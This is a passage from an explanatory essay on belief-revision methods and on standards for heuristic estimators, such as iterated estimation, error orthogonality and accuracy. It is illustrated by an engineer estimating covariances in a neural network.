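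With conditioning, she can start by ranking "both" last. If she only ever hears p, she keeps believing "only p". Once she has heard both p and q, "both" is the only world left. Lexicographic revision gives the same beliefs.

With natural revision, no starting order works:

- If "both" comes last, a stream that alternates between p and q makes her alternate between "only p" and "only q". She never believes "both", however often she hears the two reports.
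- If "both" ties with "only p" or comes before it, and the truth is "only p", she hears nothing except p. That report is true in both worlds, so "only p" never moves ahead. The same applies to "only q".

The second theorem creates a difficulty for AGM. Suppose an observer wants to know how many pairs in an endless series of networks are correlated, and from each observation she learns that the number is at most some k. Her best policy is to believe the largest number consistent with her observations. If she has learned "at most 10" and "at most 7", she should believe 7. To follow this policy by revision, she has to rank each number as more plausible than all smaller ones. Since there is no largest number, she has no most plausible world before the first observation.

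Now suppose she does start with a most plausible number, say 5, and the truth is 7. Everything she hears is also true if the number is 5, so she has no reason to give it up. Baltag and colleagues conclude from this that if the ordering has to be well-founded, meaning it has no endless series of ever more plausible worlds, then no method that keeps its beliefs when new information agrees with them is universal. AGM revision is such a method, and Grove's condition for infinitely many worlds requires a most plausible world for every consistent sentence. Well-founded orderings are enough to make conditioning and lexicographic revision universal if the reasoner can also observe the negation of anything she can observe.

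### Errors in the stream

Baltag and colleagues also allow for false observations, as long as there are finitely many and a later observation corrects each one. Lexicographic revision is still universal under this condition, but conditioning is not, because a single false observation can permanently rule out the true world.

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) defends natural revision in a narrower range of cases. Natural revision succeeds if every world has a finite set of observations that singles it out and the reasoner starts with all worlds equally plausible. The first condition holds whenever there are finitely many worlds and the reasoner can observe both sentences and their negations.

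The engineer would have to give up her presumptions to use that starting point. Baccini and colleagues find that, for the four combinations of p and q, natural revision works only if all four worlds start out tied. An observer who begins by presuming that neither pair is correlated has ranked one world above the others. If both pairs are in fact correlated, she can alternate forever between believing "only p" and "only q", as in the three-world case.

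Even a tied start fails when the stream contains errors. Suppose h1 and h2 are correlated and h2 and h3 are not, and the observer receives these reports:

1. h2 and h3 are correlated (false).
2. h1 and h2 are not correlated (false).
3. h1 and h2 are correlated.
4. h2 and h3 are not correlated, which she then hears again and again.

The stream has corrected both errors, but the first three reports only changed the order of the two worlds in which h2 and h3 are correlated. The other two worlds stayed tied, so report 4 moves them to the front together, and she never regains the belief that h1 and h2 are correlated. With lexicographic revision, she reaches the right answer as soon as report 4 arrives.

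### Whether arguments about a network form such a stream

Correct covariance calculations are true observations, so they could form a sound stream. The verdicts that the engineer's colleagues draw from them could not form one, because a's verdict, that X is above 3.5, is false. Lexicographic revision still works with some mistaken calculations if someone eventually corrects each mistake, but nothing about a network ensures that anyone will.

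Completeness is harder to satisfy. A program can calculate every covariance in a wide layer, but calculating every relation among larger groups of units is harder. In a trained network, people usually stop looking for relations long before they have listed them all. If they supply every covariance, the engineer can calculate X exactly and doesn't need a theorem about convergence. The theorems also don't limit how long her beliefs can take to become right, but she has to decide what to do about the alarm after hearing only some of the arguments.

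These results do offer some protection against selection, because they hold for every sound and complete stream. A colleague who has to reveal everything eventually can delay the reasoner but can't mislead her forever, as he could with the infinite series. In a learnable set of worlds, each world has a finite set of observations after which a reasoner with a suitable ordering can safely settle on it, whereas no finite set of terms determines the total of the series. The series also has uncountably many possible patterns of signs, which puts it outside the framework of Baltag and colleagues. Covariances that can be any real number also fall outside it, unless she rounds them.

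### Errors an estimator cannot predict

An estimator that can't promise to improve at every step can still avoid mistakes that it could have foreseen. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In its simplest form, the principle is

G(X − G(X | S) | S) = 0

The error in the estimate is X − G(X | S), and an estimator with the same arguments should estimate this error at 0. If the estimated error were 0.5, the estimate should already have been 0.5 higher. The actual error can still be large. The engineer's estimate of 4 is wrong by 2, but argument a gives her no reason to expect an error in either direction.

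The standard for constants does not guarantee this, because it covers only numbers that are written out. G(X | S) is given to the estimator as a formula that describes a long computation, so the estimator might fail to predict its own output.

A stronger form, iterated estimation, compares a set of arguments S with any smaller set R contained in it:

G(G(X | S) | R) = G(X | R)

Before the engineer hears any arguments, her best guess at what she will estimate after hearing argument a should be her current estimate, 3. She may well expect the argument to change her mind, but she should not expect it to do so in a particular direction.

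The model for this is the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A Bayesian's current estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. With the engineer's table of five possible covariances, for example, learning the sign of the largest product was equally likely to move her estimate to 3.24 or 2.76. The average of these is 3, which was her original estimate.

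For a Bayesian, this law follows from the rules of probability, but an estimator is not guaranteed to satisfy it. Argument a is a single calculation with one result, so there are no alternative outcomes to average over. G(X | {a}) is 4 whether or not anyone has worked it out, and a perfect Bayesian who had the weights would know that in advance. Iterated estimation requires an estimator that has not been given a to treat "the estimate after a" like any other quantity it hasn't calculated. This requirement has to be imposed as a further standard, and it applies to a given set of arguments, not to arguments chosen for their effect on the estimate. If a colleague promises to show the engineer whichever argument raises her estimate most, she can predict the direction of the change.

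The other strong form, error orthogonality, concerns patterns in the errors. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets R₁ and R₂ contained in S,

G((X − G(X | S)) × G(Y | R₁) | R₂) = 0

Error orthogonality means that the error in one estimate should not appear to rise or fall with any other estimate that the estimator could have made from the same arguments. Suppose that in networks like the engineer's, a high estimate of Cov(h1,h2) tends to go with an overestimate of X, because the other two covariances are usually negative in those cases. She could then improve her estimates of X by subtracting some multiple of her estimate of Cov(h1,h2). The other two covariances were negative in the running example, but one network is not enough to establish a pattern, and error orthogonality requires a correction only if she has arguments that reveal one.

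### Accuracy as an alternative

Both strong forms require an estimator to estimate its own output, and Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties with this. First, an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that returns G(X | R) as the value of G(G(X | S) | R), without making any of its other estimates more sensible. Second, a good estimator is likely to be a complicated algorithm, which makes its output hard to reason about.

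They therefore tried an objective standard, called accuracy, which checks an estimator's errors against true values. It requires a probability distribution over the quantities to estimate and a predictor Z, which is some number that one can calculate for each quantity. An estimator f is accurate with respect to Z if, on average over the distribution,

E[(Y − f(Y)) × Z] = 0

If Z is always 1, the errors only have to average out to 0. An estimator can achieve that by always giving the average of all the true values. More informative predictors make the standard stricter, because the errors must not vary with any of them.

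Christiano and colleagues tested accuracy on two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of several quantities with a joint bell-shaped distribution. They proved that computing an accurate estimator that is linear in the predictors is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method. They conjecture that every accurate estimator for this problem is intractable. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but they left the general case open.

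The second problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks one number from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products from every such choice. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. With three predictors, linear regression produces an accurate estimator, since it weights the predictors so that the errors are unrelated to them. But the estimate is sometimes negative for a table of only positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. Christiano and colleagues found a more natural way to combine the same predictors that avoids these negative estimates, but it is not accurate.

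They concluded that the objective approach is unlikely to succeed and left open whether any formal version of the principle matches their intuitions about how an estimator should behave.
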